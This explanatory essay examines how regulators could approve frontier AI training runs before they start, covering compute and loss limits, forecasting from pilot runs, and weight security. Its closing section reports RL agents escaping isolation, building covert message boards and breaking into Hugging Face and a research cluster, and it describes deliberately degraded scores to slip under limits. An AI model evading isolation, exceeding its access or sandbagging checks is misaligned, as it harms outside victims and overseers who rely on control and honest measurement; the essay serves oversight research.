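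Distillation causes a different accounting problem. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher," which takes much less compute than training the student to the same standard from scratch. Epoch AI cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities using 3 percent of the training compute. Regulators usually count only the student's training. That may not matter much when the teacher has gone through approval, because the student is likely to be weaker. It matters more if the teacher belongs to someone else, or if the developer then improves the student with reinforcement learning.

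Developers also use compute to generate training data and to build reward models, which score another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating data with GPT-4o used about a quarter of the pretraining budget. Epoch AI points out that rules differ on whether to count this work, and that nobody understands well how much each kind of compute contributes to the finished model. A developer near the threshold could shift compute into a category that doesn't count. It can also improve a finished model without more training by giving it a web browser or a coding environment.

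Epoch AI nevertheless sees some value in using compute, because developers decide roughly how much to use before training, auditors can check the amount afterward, and the most advanced capabilities will probably still appear where spending is highest. The first advantage is hard to replace when approval must come before training starts.

### A limit on pretraining loss

If algorithmic progress makes compute a misleading measure, one answer is to measure the result of training instead. Better methods lower a model's loss, so a limit on loss accounts for them automatically. Pachocki proposed common limits on loss on November 22, 2026, and published OpenAI's internal figures to start the discussion.

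overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main ones. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. These differences look tiny, but they are easier to grasp as probabilities. A log-perplexity of *L* means that the model gave the correct next token a probability of e^(−L), taking the geometric mean over the whole text. That was 37 percent for GPT-3.5 and 47 percent for the mathematical model, and it would be about 50 percent in the range Pachocki is worried about.

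He does not know what the new capabilities will be, and he expects the usual ways of auditing models to work less well on them. Before crossing the first limit, developers would therefore need better auditing methods, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. He does not propose an exact number for the limit. After others criticized the idea, several OpenAI employees replied that the company was not making a specific proposal.

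Pachocki himself acknowledged four weaknesses, which Larsen and colleagues list in their analysis for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. First, companies' loss figures are hard to compare. Second, loss has no direct connection to tests of what a model can do. Third, it leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Fourth, nobody knows how low loss can go, so it's hard to say how much further improvement a given limit would prevent. Because Larsen and colleagues think AI development should slow down now, they are not troubled by the second and fourth weaknesses, which mostly concern when to impose a limit.

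Loss per token is hard to compare between companies partly because Anthropic uses smaller tokens, which Davidmanheim says would make its models seem much closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. A company that divides the passage into 250 tokens gets a loss per token of 0.80, while one that divides it into 350 gets 0.57, which is well past the range that worries Pachocki. Dividing by characters instead gives 0.20 for both. OpenAI employees replied that this sort of adjustment is easy, and they seem to be right. Davidmanheim's remaining complaint is that a company that wants a common rule should not leave its competitors to explain why the first draft is unfair to them.

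The choice of test data is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI tests on its own code, which competitors do not have. Kaplan has replied with Anthropic's loss curve, but Anthropic also tests on its own code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains that only the slopes of the two curves are therefore comparable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared dataset. It would have to stay secret, because a developer that trained on it would get an artificially low loss. A developer that wanted to stay under the limit could also make its model do badly on it.

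### What a loss limit misses

Kaplan's main objection is that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. He compares OpenAI's losses with scores on an index of general capability that Anthropic uses internally.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, on a smaller scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's graph despite being almost three years apart. A developer could have made nearly all of that period's progress without reaching a limit set just below GPT-4's loss.

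Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure this gap. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and corrected their losses for differences in tokens. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 percent of the progress would have continued under a cap (95 percent confidence interval: 35 to 75 percent).

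Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, and warns that the result may not apply to the leading companies' models. His sample of nineteen models is also small. Under a real cap, companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else, so well over half of progress might continue. One criticism of OpenAI's graph is that newer models may do better on code just because they train on more of it. Ivanov's study helps to answer this, because he got similar results with ordinary web text.

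Kaplan also objects that developers could evade a limit with almost no downside. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article, summarizes his point that changes to training can make the loss look worse without making the model any weaker. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns Z a probability of zero, and since −ln 0 is infinite, one Z in the test text makes its loss infinite, even though the model could still be extremely capable.

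An auditor would notice a missing letter, but a developer could choose a less obvious fault. Suppose it neglects one unusual type of text that makes up 2 percent of the test, raising the loss on those tokens from 0.7 to 5.0. The average loss rises by 0.086, more than half a year's progress at OpenAI's recent pace. The developer can repair the fault with a little extra training after the measurement. To catch this, Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and datasets, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the developer has hidden.

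Honest changes to training could also cause disputes. A company might train its models to predict several tokens at a time instead of one, or to fill in gaps. Their loss on the standard test could get worse as a result, and the auditors would have to decide whether that counted as cheating. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to game than most other measures, unless a company deliberately sabotages its score on a known dataset.

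Kaplan's third objection is the most serious, because it implies that a limit could make development more dangerous. Companies that cannot lower their loss will do more reinforcement learning, and he thinks this stage is more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings where models practice tasks, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A model that earns rewards by exploiting a badly designed task may learn to do the same elsewhere.

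Larsen and colleagues accept part of this. They find it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then find ways around the limit. They would still start with the limit as a first standard, and companies could then add others, ideally including one on the discovery of new training methods. In a reply to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that any limit on creating capable models is a bad way to slow AI down, and says he would rather cap the compute that companies use.

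The disagreement depends partly on how long the loss limit would be the only standard. Kaplan's worry would be minor if companies agreed on the limit and added rules for reinforcement learning within months. But if the limit took years to negotiate and no other rules followed, companies would have had years of encouragement to rely on reinforcement learning, the riskier stage.

Alongside loss, Kaplan suggests tracking a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear, but none of them can be determined from the plan for a run. The first two require a finished model, and the third describes a whole company.

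### Turning a loss limit into a launch gate

A loss limit has a similar problem. Engineers measure loss while a model trains, so the limit would ordinarily take effect mid-run, when the model's loss fell to that level. By then the developer might have spent most of the money. The limit can apply before a run starts only if the developer predicts the final loss, usually from a scaling law and pilot runs, and has to get approval when the prediction falls below the limit.

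The rule must allow for error in the prediction. Suppose the limit is a loss of 0.70 and a developer predicts 0.71, give or take 0.02. The final loss could be from 0.69 to 0.73. A cautious rule would require approval because part of that range is below the limit. A lenient one would let the run start without approval and rely on someone to stop it if its loss reached 0.70. An error of 0.02 was nearly a year of progress at OpenAI's pace before 2026, but it is about seven weeks at the pace Cotra and colleagues calculate for the period since.

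Developers would also have a reason to forecast a higher loss than they expect, since doing so could let them avoid review. Reactor operators must stop if the reactor goes critical earlier than they predicted. A loss-based approval requirement would need a similar rule for models that turn out better than their developers forecast.

### Expected capability and new methods

Developers could instead be required to get approval when they expect a new model to have dangerous capabilities, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon or do the work of the developer's own researchers. AI companies already base most of their safety thresholds on capabilities like these, though they usually apply them to decisions about release. For biological threats, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, rates capability thresholds as a better guide to risk than compute thresholds, but describes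 compute thresholds as relatively easy to measure.

No one can test a model's capabilities before it is trained. In response to OpenAI's graph, Eliezer Yudkowsky said that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. If he is right, an approval requirement based on expected capabilities would depend on forecasts that no one knows how to make. The company that wants to start the run would also usually make the forecast, and outsiders could not tell an honest mistake from a self-serving one.

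Developers could avoid some of the guesswork by using the last model's results. If a company's existing model came close to a dangerous capability, every larger or improved run after it would need approval. Kaplan's three measures would work this way, even though they don't directly measure the next model. Such a rule would miss a sudden jump in capability after a model that had seemed safe, and it would never apply to a new company's first run.

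A trigger based on method would cover some of those jumps. The Department of Energy requires a readiness review after a major modification to a facility but not after a routine restart. A launch gate could likewise let developers repeat an approved training method but require new approval before they try a different one. This would be particularly useful alongside a loss limit, because a scaling law fitted to one training method can give wrong predictions for another. Nobody seems to have worked out such a trigger in detail, although Caputo recommends that regulators monitor algorithmic innovation.

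It would be difficult to define what counts as a new method. Raschka observes that some pretraining gains come from fairly boring work, such as deciding how much code to include in the data, and almost every large run changes something of this kind. Requiring approval for all such changes would hold up nearly every large run, but requiring it only for dramatic ones would let a developer introduce a new method in small steps. Developers would also have to describe their methods, which are among their most valuable secrets, to the reviewers.

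### Two thresholds instead of one

A proposal on LessWrong goes back to measuring compute and tries to fix that approach by setting two thresholds. Above the lower one, the Frontier threshold, independent inspectors must oversee the run. They would test the model for dangerous capabilities at various points during training and could pause it if they saw evidence of danger. Above the higher one, the Horizon threshold, runs are forbidden by default. To get an exception, a developer would have to convince a supermajority of an expert board that its safety measures were adequate, and representatives of every party to the international rules would also have to agree. Only runs above the Horizon threshold need approval before they start; a developer can start a run between the two thresholds without persuading anyone that it is safe.

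Both thresholds would count the compute in a model's entire ancestry, which includes any earlier model the developer is training further, any model that may have written some of the training data, and the ancestors of all of these. Splitting a run in two would no longer keep it under a threshold, and a distilled model's total would include its teacher's. The count would also weight operations by numerical precision, from 0.7 for a 4-bit multiplication to 1.33 for a 64-bit one.

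Taken literally, this rule goes too far. The web now contains a lot of AI-written text, so a student who trained a small model on recent web pages might have to count the compute behind GPT-4 and many other systems. The proposal exempts models that start from random numbers and use only data that provably existed before September 2021, but the student could qualify only by leaving out everything written since then.

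Both lines would rise slightly every day, so that the end of a pause did not release a sudden burst of progress. A board of experts could vote to lower them quickly when someone found a more efficient way to train. If training efficiency improved sixfold a year, a line would have to fall by about half a percent a day to keep the same capability on the same side of it. Since the lines would rise by default, the board would have to keep lowering them, and it could do that only if it heard about discoveries that companies have good commercial reasons to keep secret.

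## What can be predicted before a run begins

A decision to approve a run before it starts can be no more reliable than the forecast it is based on. Engineers can predict pretraining loss quite accurately from small runs that use the same recipe, and they can often predict scores on ordinary tests to within a few points. A reviewer would most like to know which dangerous abilities the model will have after reinforcement learning, but the methods for predicting that are much weaker.

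### Fitting the pilot runs

The scaling law given earlier has separate terms for parameters and training tokens. If a developer keeps the two in a fixed proportion, it can replace both with total compute, *C*:

$$L(C)=E+A\,C^{-b}$$

*E* is again the floor, and *b* determines how quickly the loss approaches it as compute grows. Engineers fit the three constants to the final losses of pilot models of increasing size.

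Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on a reasoning model, describes a ladder of this kind, with models ranging from 365 million to 35.6 billion active parameters. The team tests proposed changes at several sizes before adopting them, because an improvement in a small model often fades in a larger one.

To illustrate the extrapolation, suppose the fit gives *E* = 1.5 and *b* = 0.1, and the largest pilot used 10^22 FLOP and finished with a loss of 2.30. That loss is 0.80 above the floor, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies this gap by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79. The last two columns give the predictions if the true value of *b* is slightly lower or higher.

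| Compute (FLOP) | Gap above floor | Predicted loss | If *b* = 0.09 | If *b* = 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 0.80 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 10^23 | 0.64 | 2.14 | 2.15 | 2.12 |
| 10^24 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.03 | 1.98 |
| 2×10^26 | 0.30 | 1.80 | 1.83 | 1.77 |

An error of 0.01 in *b* produces a band 0.03 wide at 10^23 FLOP and 0.06 wide at 2×10^26. Small differences matter at the larger scale because the curve is very flat there. On the central formula, getting from 1.80 down to 1.77 would take 2.7 times as much compute. Reviewers who accept the 0.06 band can't tell whether they are approving the model described in the plan or one equivalent to a model trained with more than 5×10^26 FLOP.

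Pilot runs may not determine *b*, because a change in *E* can offset a change in *b*. If the pilots follow the formula exactly, their losses at 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP are 2.768, 2.507 and 2.300. A curve with *E* = 1.6 and *b* = 0.111 passes through the first and last points and misses the middle one by only 0.003, about as much as two runs of the same recipe can differ by chance. But this curve predicts a different loss for the full run, 1.83.

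The best remedy is a bigger pilot. The invented forecast extrapolates too far, to 20,000 times the compute of its largest pilot. A pilot with one three-hundredth of the final compute would cost about $1.3 million at the rental price used earlier, compared with $381 million for the full run. The same error in *b* would then move the final prediction by only about 0.017 in either direction.

### How well loss forecasts have worked

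Marin, a group that develops models in the open, has tried an extrapolation of about this length. According to *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the page for one of Marin's pilot models, the team registered a forecast before it trained a 25-billion-parameter model using 10^23 FLOP. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run and came within 0.2 percent of the final loss. In the invented case, an error of 0.2 percent would be less than 0.004.

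Registering a forecast before the run prevents anyone from picking whichever fit looks best after seeing the result. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from much smaller runs, but outsiders learned of the prediction only when the company announced the finished model in 2023.

Marin later registered a predicted loss of 2.252 for a different design, with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active at a time. Liang (2026) announced in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the finished model beat the forecast. Engineers naturally count that as good news, but at a launch gate, a model that beat its forecast by more than the expected error would be a warning, much like a reactor that goes critical early.

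Each Marin run used about 1/2,000 as much compute as the 58-day example. Large companies presumably have forecasts for bigger models, but they rarely publish them, so reviewers would need to see a company's record of predictions and results. A developer that had predicted its last five models' results to within 0.01 would deserve more trust than one with a formula but no track record.

Forecasts are most likely to fail when the full run differs from the pilots. Microsoft AI ran most of its model design experiments with 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, but its main runs typically use 500 to 1,000, so a formula fitted to the experiments may not hold for the main runs. The formula also assumes a steady supply of new data. If a developer runs short and repeats its data many times, a larger model can start memorizing it and do worse on held-out text, which a curve that always falls cannot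 predict.

Training can also go wrong. Marin scaled up a recipe that had worked well at 8 billion parameters to 32 billion. The loss became unstable between 70,000 and 80,000 training steps, and the team had to change the run to fix it.

### From loss to abilities

Reviewers care about loss mainly because of what it implies about a model's abilities, which are harder to predict than loss. Engineers usually predict the loss from compute, then use results from other models to convert it into a test score. Any error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted score.

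Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tried skipping the middle step. The researchers, working at Apple, ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They found that for a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a simple formula links accuracy *Q* directly to compute:

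$$-\ln Q=\frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Scores on multiple-choice tests are rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. Suppose a model trained with 10^22 FLOP gets half the questions right and α is 0.3. The formula then gives an accuracy of 6 percent at 10^20 FLOP, 25 percent at 10^21, 71 percent at 10^23 and 84 percent at 10^24. Accuracy climbs slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches 100 percent.

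To test the formula, the researchers fitted it to runs between 3×10^18 and 6×10^21 FLOP, then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute as the largest of those runs. The predictions were off by an average of 2 percentage points, or 4.7 percent of the score. The error was half a point on a set of science questions and 5.6 points on grade-school mathematics problems. This accuracy is good, but the extrapolation was short. The largest model used about 4×10^22 FLOP, one five-thousandth of the example run, and none of the tests measured a dangerous ability.

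Another limitation matters more for safety. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula only to models that scored at least five points better than guessing, because lower scores were too noisy. If every pilot model scores zero on a test of, say, planning a cyberattack, the formula can't be fitted.

A model can improve steadily at a task while its success rate stays near zero. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which the model must get right. If it succeeds at each step half the time, it completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. At 70 percent per step it completes the task 3 percent of the time, and at 90 percent it does so 35 percent of the time. Someone who looked only at completed tasks would see a sudden jump, even though the underlying skill had improved gradually.

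In Marin's experiments, accuracy stays close to chance below about 10^21 FLOP, while the probability that a model gives to the correct answer is already rising smoothly. Marin therefore forecasts this probability and converts it into a score using results from other models. A developer could do the same for the separate steps of a dangerous task. It would still have to guess which steps matter, and the conversion could be wrong if the new model combines its skills in a way earlier ones did not.

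Some sudden jumps in ability may be real. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that total loss can be predicted before training, but that the same approach can fail for individual abilities because of abrupt transitions during training. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) calls the varied ways tasks respond to scale a major obstacle. It replaces the fixed formula with a neural network that forecasts from richer information than loss or compute alone. This may improve the predictions, but reviewers would find it harder to see why the network made a particular forecast.

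Researchers have made some progress in forecasting specific behaviors. The survey describes work that uses smaller models and early checkpoints of the same run to predict whether a model will memorize a particular passage. It also cites a 2025 study by Jones and colleagues, who forecast behavior such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis or seeking power. They queried an existing model and estimated how often rare behavior would appear across many more queries than they had tried. Their method would help with a decision about release, but it can't predict before training whether a model will know the chemistry.

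For a launch decision, an upper estimate is more useful than an average. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the highest score a developer could attain after all later training, given its pretraining compute. These limits are mostly stable over time, so a curve fitted to older models still works for newer ones. The exception is mathematical reasoning, where the limit has kept rising. This matters because many of the abilities that worry reviewers depend on reasoning, which is also where reinforcement learning has made the most difference.

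### Forecasting the reinforcement learning stage

Researchers have recently begun to look for scaling laws for reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the share of tasks that a model solves, *R*, with an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

Here *C* is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, *R*₀ is the score before it starts, *A* is the ceiling, *C*_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and *B* controls the steepness. The study found this curve more stable than the power law that engineers use for pretraining, provided the very earliest part of the run was left out.

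It is hard to predict the ceiling of an S-shaped curve from its early part. For example, a model that starts at 20 percent, with *B* = 1, a ceiling of 80 percent and a *C*_mid of 1 (in any unit of compute), reaches 25.5 percent after a tenth of a unit. A second model with the same start and *B*, but a ceiling of 60 percent and a *C*_mid of 0.67, reaches 25.2 percent. No realistic test could tell the two apart at that point, but after ten units the first scores about 75 percent and the second about 58.

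*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) ran into this problem. Most of its reinforcement learning runs covered only the early part of the curve, and it could fit the whole shape only for models with 20 million parameters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and code. Both an S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute matched the observed results well, though only the S-shaped curve has a ceiling. The study fitted them to the first 200 training steps and extended them to step 350, less than a doubling. By contrast, Microsoft AI has sustained roughly straight-line gains against the logarithm of compute over thousands of steps.

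Longer extrapolations have worked in simpler settings. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) predicted results in two video-game environments with up to a hundred times more compute. The predictions benefited from measuring performance with an Elo score, a relative rating like those used in chess, instead of the average reward. According to the study, however, reinforcement learning still lacks a guiding principle for predictable scaling. Results are also much easier to predict in a game with fixed rules than for an agent with internet access.

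In the study of small reasoning models, those with lower pretraining loss did better after reinforcement learning. The correlations were between −0.93 and −0.99 and strengthened with more reinforcement learning. This is compatible with Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o and o3, because the small models all went through a comparable reinforcement learning process, while OpenAI's received very different amounts and kinds. Loss may therefore predict which of two pretrained models will benefit more from a given process, without predicting what a new process will achieve.

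A developer could use this by putting its pilot models through a small version of the planned reinforcement learning stage. The forecast would be best for tasks similar to the training tasks, because *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* checks its curves on such tasks. The curves don't show whether practice at fixing software also makes a model better at breaking into it.

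### The break in OpenAI's trend

OpenAI's published losses appear hard to forecast from earlier trends. Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines to them, and the yearly fall in log-perplexity steepens about sevenfold from the first line to the second, from 0.022 to 0.156, in early 2026. Extending the first line from February to November 2026 gives a drop of about 0.02, whereas the second line gives 0.12. METR has since put the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

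But those lines run through different generations of models, and the horizontal axis is time. A scaling law describes what happens when a developer gives one recipe more compute, so the trend over time can break sharply while the scaling law still holds. In the invented case, suppose a company raises its compute from 10^24 to 2×10^24 FLOP over three years, then jumps to 2×10^26 in the fourth. Its loss would fall by about 0.01 a year at first and then by 0.17 in the fourth year, even though every model matched the formula exactly.

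Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The break coincides with a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's Greg Brockman described in similar terms. gw considers this the leading explanation but does not claim it is certain.

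Better methods could also have changed the constants in the formula. An old fit would then have failed, but engineers could have made a new forecast from pilots on the new recipe. This would be a problem for a launch gate only if the new forecast had also been wrong. OpenAI's chart doesn't show whether that happened, because it has dates but no predictions. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP, which would at least separate the effect of bigger runs from the effect of better methods.

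Part of the break may come from the measurements. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artifact, and that OpenAI admits its held-out dataset is small. The figures also may not correct for a change OpenAI made between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how it divides text into tokens. The newer method packs more text into each token, so without a correction the early progress would look slower than it was. Mowshowitz doubts that an artifact explains the graph's shape, and the rapid fall in 2026 came well after the change in tokens.

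The bigger problem for reviewers is that abilities did not follow the same pattern. Techkoll reports that neither METR's capability index nor Epoch AI's has a matching break in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports an earlier break in April 2024, when the best score on its index started rising about 90 percent faster, around the time that reasoning models arrived. But OpenAI's losses were barely moving then. Three METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, for instance to reason through a problem, and that this can improve independently of loss.

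### What to put in the launch file

A developer's launch file should give a central estimate for the final loss, the pilot results behind it, and the accuracy of the developer's earlier forecasts. It should also give a tolerance band for each planned checkpoint, so that people can notice unexpected results before the budget is spent.

Engineers can't read those bands straight off the formula. A checkpoint a quarter of the way through a run is a full-sized model that has seen only a quarter of its data. Developers also usually make the adjustments to a model smaller near the end of training, which lowers its loss further. To get comparable figures, engineers can take a copy of the checkpoint, finish it off with a short period of smaller adjustments, and measure that. For the invented run, with a band of 0.02 on either side, the entries might be:

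| Day | Share of run | Spent so far | Expected loss | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10% | $38 million | 1.88 | 1.86–1.90 |
| 14 | 25% | $95 million | 1.84 | 1.82–1.86 |
| 29 | 50% | $190 million | 1.82 | 1.80–1.84 |
| 58 | 100% | $381 million | 1.80 | 1.78–1.82 |

Even this band is fairly loose. A model could reach 1.82 on day 14, two weeks ahead of its forecast, without triggering anything. A tighter band would catch that but cause more false alarms, each costing $6.6 million for every day the chips stand idle. Accuracy like Marin's would justify a much narrower band. The developer should set the width before the run, and nobody should be able to widen the band after seeing a result.

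The file should then say what happens if the loss falls outside the band. If the loss is too low, engineers would pause the run, test the checkpoint for the dangerous abilities they had planned to look for at the end, and refit the forecast before anyone decides whether to continue. If it is too high, they would pause and look for a fault in the data, software or hardware. Brief spikes are common, so the rule should apply to the loss averaged over several hours.

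The file should list abilities separately, with an upper estimate for each test beside the score of the developer's last model. If every pilot scored no better than chance, the developer should state that it has no forecast, because a reviewer could easily mistake a row of zeros for a prediction of zero. For reinforcement learning, the developer should state how much it plans to do and on what kinds of task. It should also set a point, a few hundred steps into that stage, at which it will replace its original guess with a curve fitted to the model's own results.

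## What must be checked before compute is committed

Besides forecasts, reviewers need the launch file to include evidence that the developer can run its machines reliably, keep control of the model and stop if something goes wrong. Companies already collect some of this evidence to protect their own money. They have less reason to collect the rest, because outsiders would suffer much of the harm if a model escaped or somebody stole it.

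### What companies check for their own sake

In the 58-day example, the chips cost $6.6 million a day, so a company has good reason to find faults before the run starts. Before training GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025, OpenAI carried out several very large trial runs. The training run needed more chips than any one of OpenAI's clusters had, so engineers had to spread it over several clusters and could not reuse the software that had trained GPT-4.

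OpenAI's engineers still launched the run with problems unsolved. In a discussion OpenAI published in April 2025, its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, described this as normal, since delaying a launch to fix everything has its own drawbacks. At one point the run was so slow that a status tracker showed about two years remaining. The estimate fell as engineers fixed the main faults. One fault was easy to ignore because it crashed the job only once every hundred or thousand steps, but they kept looking and traced it to a summing function in a standard software library.

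OpenAI informally sorted its problems into pre-start and post-start findings, much as the Department of Energy's reviewers do. It could tolerate some mistakes because they usually resulted in a slow run.

Smaller developers publish more detail. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide from the AI model-sharing company Hugging Face, describes how a team trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 384 chips. In its "preflight checklist," the team stress-tests the chips, confirms that the software saves checkpoints and resumes from them automatically, sets up the evaluations and rereads the settings.

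That team still had to start again after about a trillion of its planned 11 trillion tokens. The loss looked normal, but the model scored lower on tests than it should have. Engineers found that chips sharing the work of a single layer had all started from the same random numbers. Each pilot model fit on one chip, so the pilots could not have revealed the fault. A pilot therefore has to use the full run's software layout as well as its recipe. Pilot runs, debugging and the restart took 161,280 chip-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run. At the October rental price, that comes to $442,000 on top of the main run's $758,000.

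Hardware also fails constantly at large scale. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of up to 16,384 chips, or one about every three hours. If the 100,000 chips in the example failed at the same rate, the run would stop about every 30 minutes. The share of time that produces useful work is roughly

$$\frac{T-c/2}{T+r}$$

where *T* is the average running time between failures, *c* is the time between checkpoints and *r* is the time needed to restart. With *T* at 30 minutes and the other two at 10 minutes, the share is 63 percent. The 58-day run takes 93 days and costs an extra $230 million. If engineers cut both to two minutes, the share is 91 percent and the run takes 64 days.

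For this reason, companies run new chips at full load before a launch, which they call burn-in, so that weak chips fail early. They also practice restarting. Reviewers can check the burn-in records and watch a restart. The restart matters because a company that can restart easily loses little by halting. In the example, an hour's halt costs about $275,000.

Checks on the training data can serve safety too. A developer that wants a model to know little about making pathogens can filter out documents on the subject before the run. Reviewers cannot read trillions of tokens, but they can test the filter by planting dangerous documents in a sample and counting how many it catches.

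### Security of the weights

A thief can copy a model as soon as the first checkpoint exists, so security protections have to be in place by then. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's framework calls for encrypting unreleased weights, requiring more than one person to approve sensitive actions, and restricting outgoing network connections.

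Limiting outbound bandwidth works partly because models are so large. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes. A thief who can send out a gigabyte per second can steal it in 33 minutes. If the network allows only ten megabytes per second, the theft takes 56 hours, which gives the security team a reasonable chance of noticing.

Reviewers can test how well a developer would protect the model's weights from theft before the model exists, because the buildings, network and staff are already there. The developer could store a file of random numbers the same size as the planned model and hire a team to try to steal it. Reviewers would also want a list of everyone who will be able to read the weights, with the reason each person needs access.

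A successful test would be good evidence that the developer can stop criminals and most dishonest employees. It would be much weaker evidence that the developer can stop a foreign intelligence service, which may have methods that no hired team can imitate. Hastings-Woodhouse cites research by the policy institute RAND, which found that companies may be unable to stop determined states without government help. The reviewers should therefore record which thieves the developer claims it can stop, and which ones it has no evidence of being able to stop.

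### Isolation and monitoring of agents

The case for checking isolation and monitoring comes mostly from events at OpenAI in 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they began in May, during reinforcement learning on research models that the company did not intend to release. In many of the training environments, the agents were not allowed to use the internet or contact one another. They found ways to do both through a shared internal service, which they turned into a message board.

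An internal team noticed some of this in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool raised another alert on June 27. On July 4 the agents' activity made the service fail. When security staff rebuilt it, they accidentally erased the message board, which the leaders handling the problem did not know existed. OpenAI then resumed its tests of the models' hacking skills.

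By July 8 the agents had a new message board. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some agents looked for answers elsewhere and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the victims included four other services, which OpenAI did not name. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack.

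On July 20, OpenAI connected the activity to the Hugging Face break-in, which Hugging Face had disclosed publicly four days earlier. The agents gained no points from this. Many already had the answer the grading software required but kept going because they wrongly believed the software would also check their method.

A check at release would not have helped, because OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible. A check of the planned test alone would not have helped either, because the agents had begun communicating two months earlier, during training. The company had tested the isolated environment and believed it was sound. It had also invested heavily in monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but was not running them on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate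 is probably too favorable, because the company had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The company restarted the large run on August 28, after putting its new requirements in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). By late October it was monitoring every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

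The monitoring starts with detectors that use little compute and examine the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to AI reviewers that use more compute, read the model's reasoning and actions, and can alert staff. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much compute as the activity it monitors. If a developer spent $100 million generating agents' attempts at tasks, monitoring would add about $20 million. A company under pressure might want to save that money, so the people reviewing the training run should confirm that the budget includes it.

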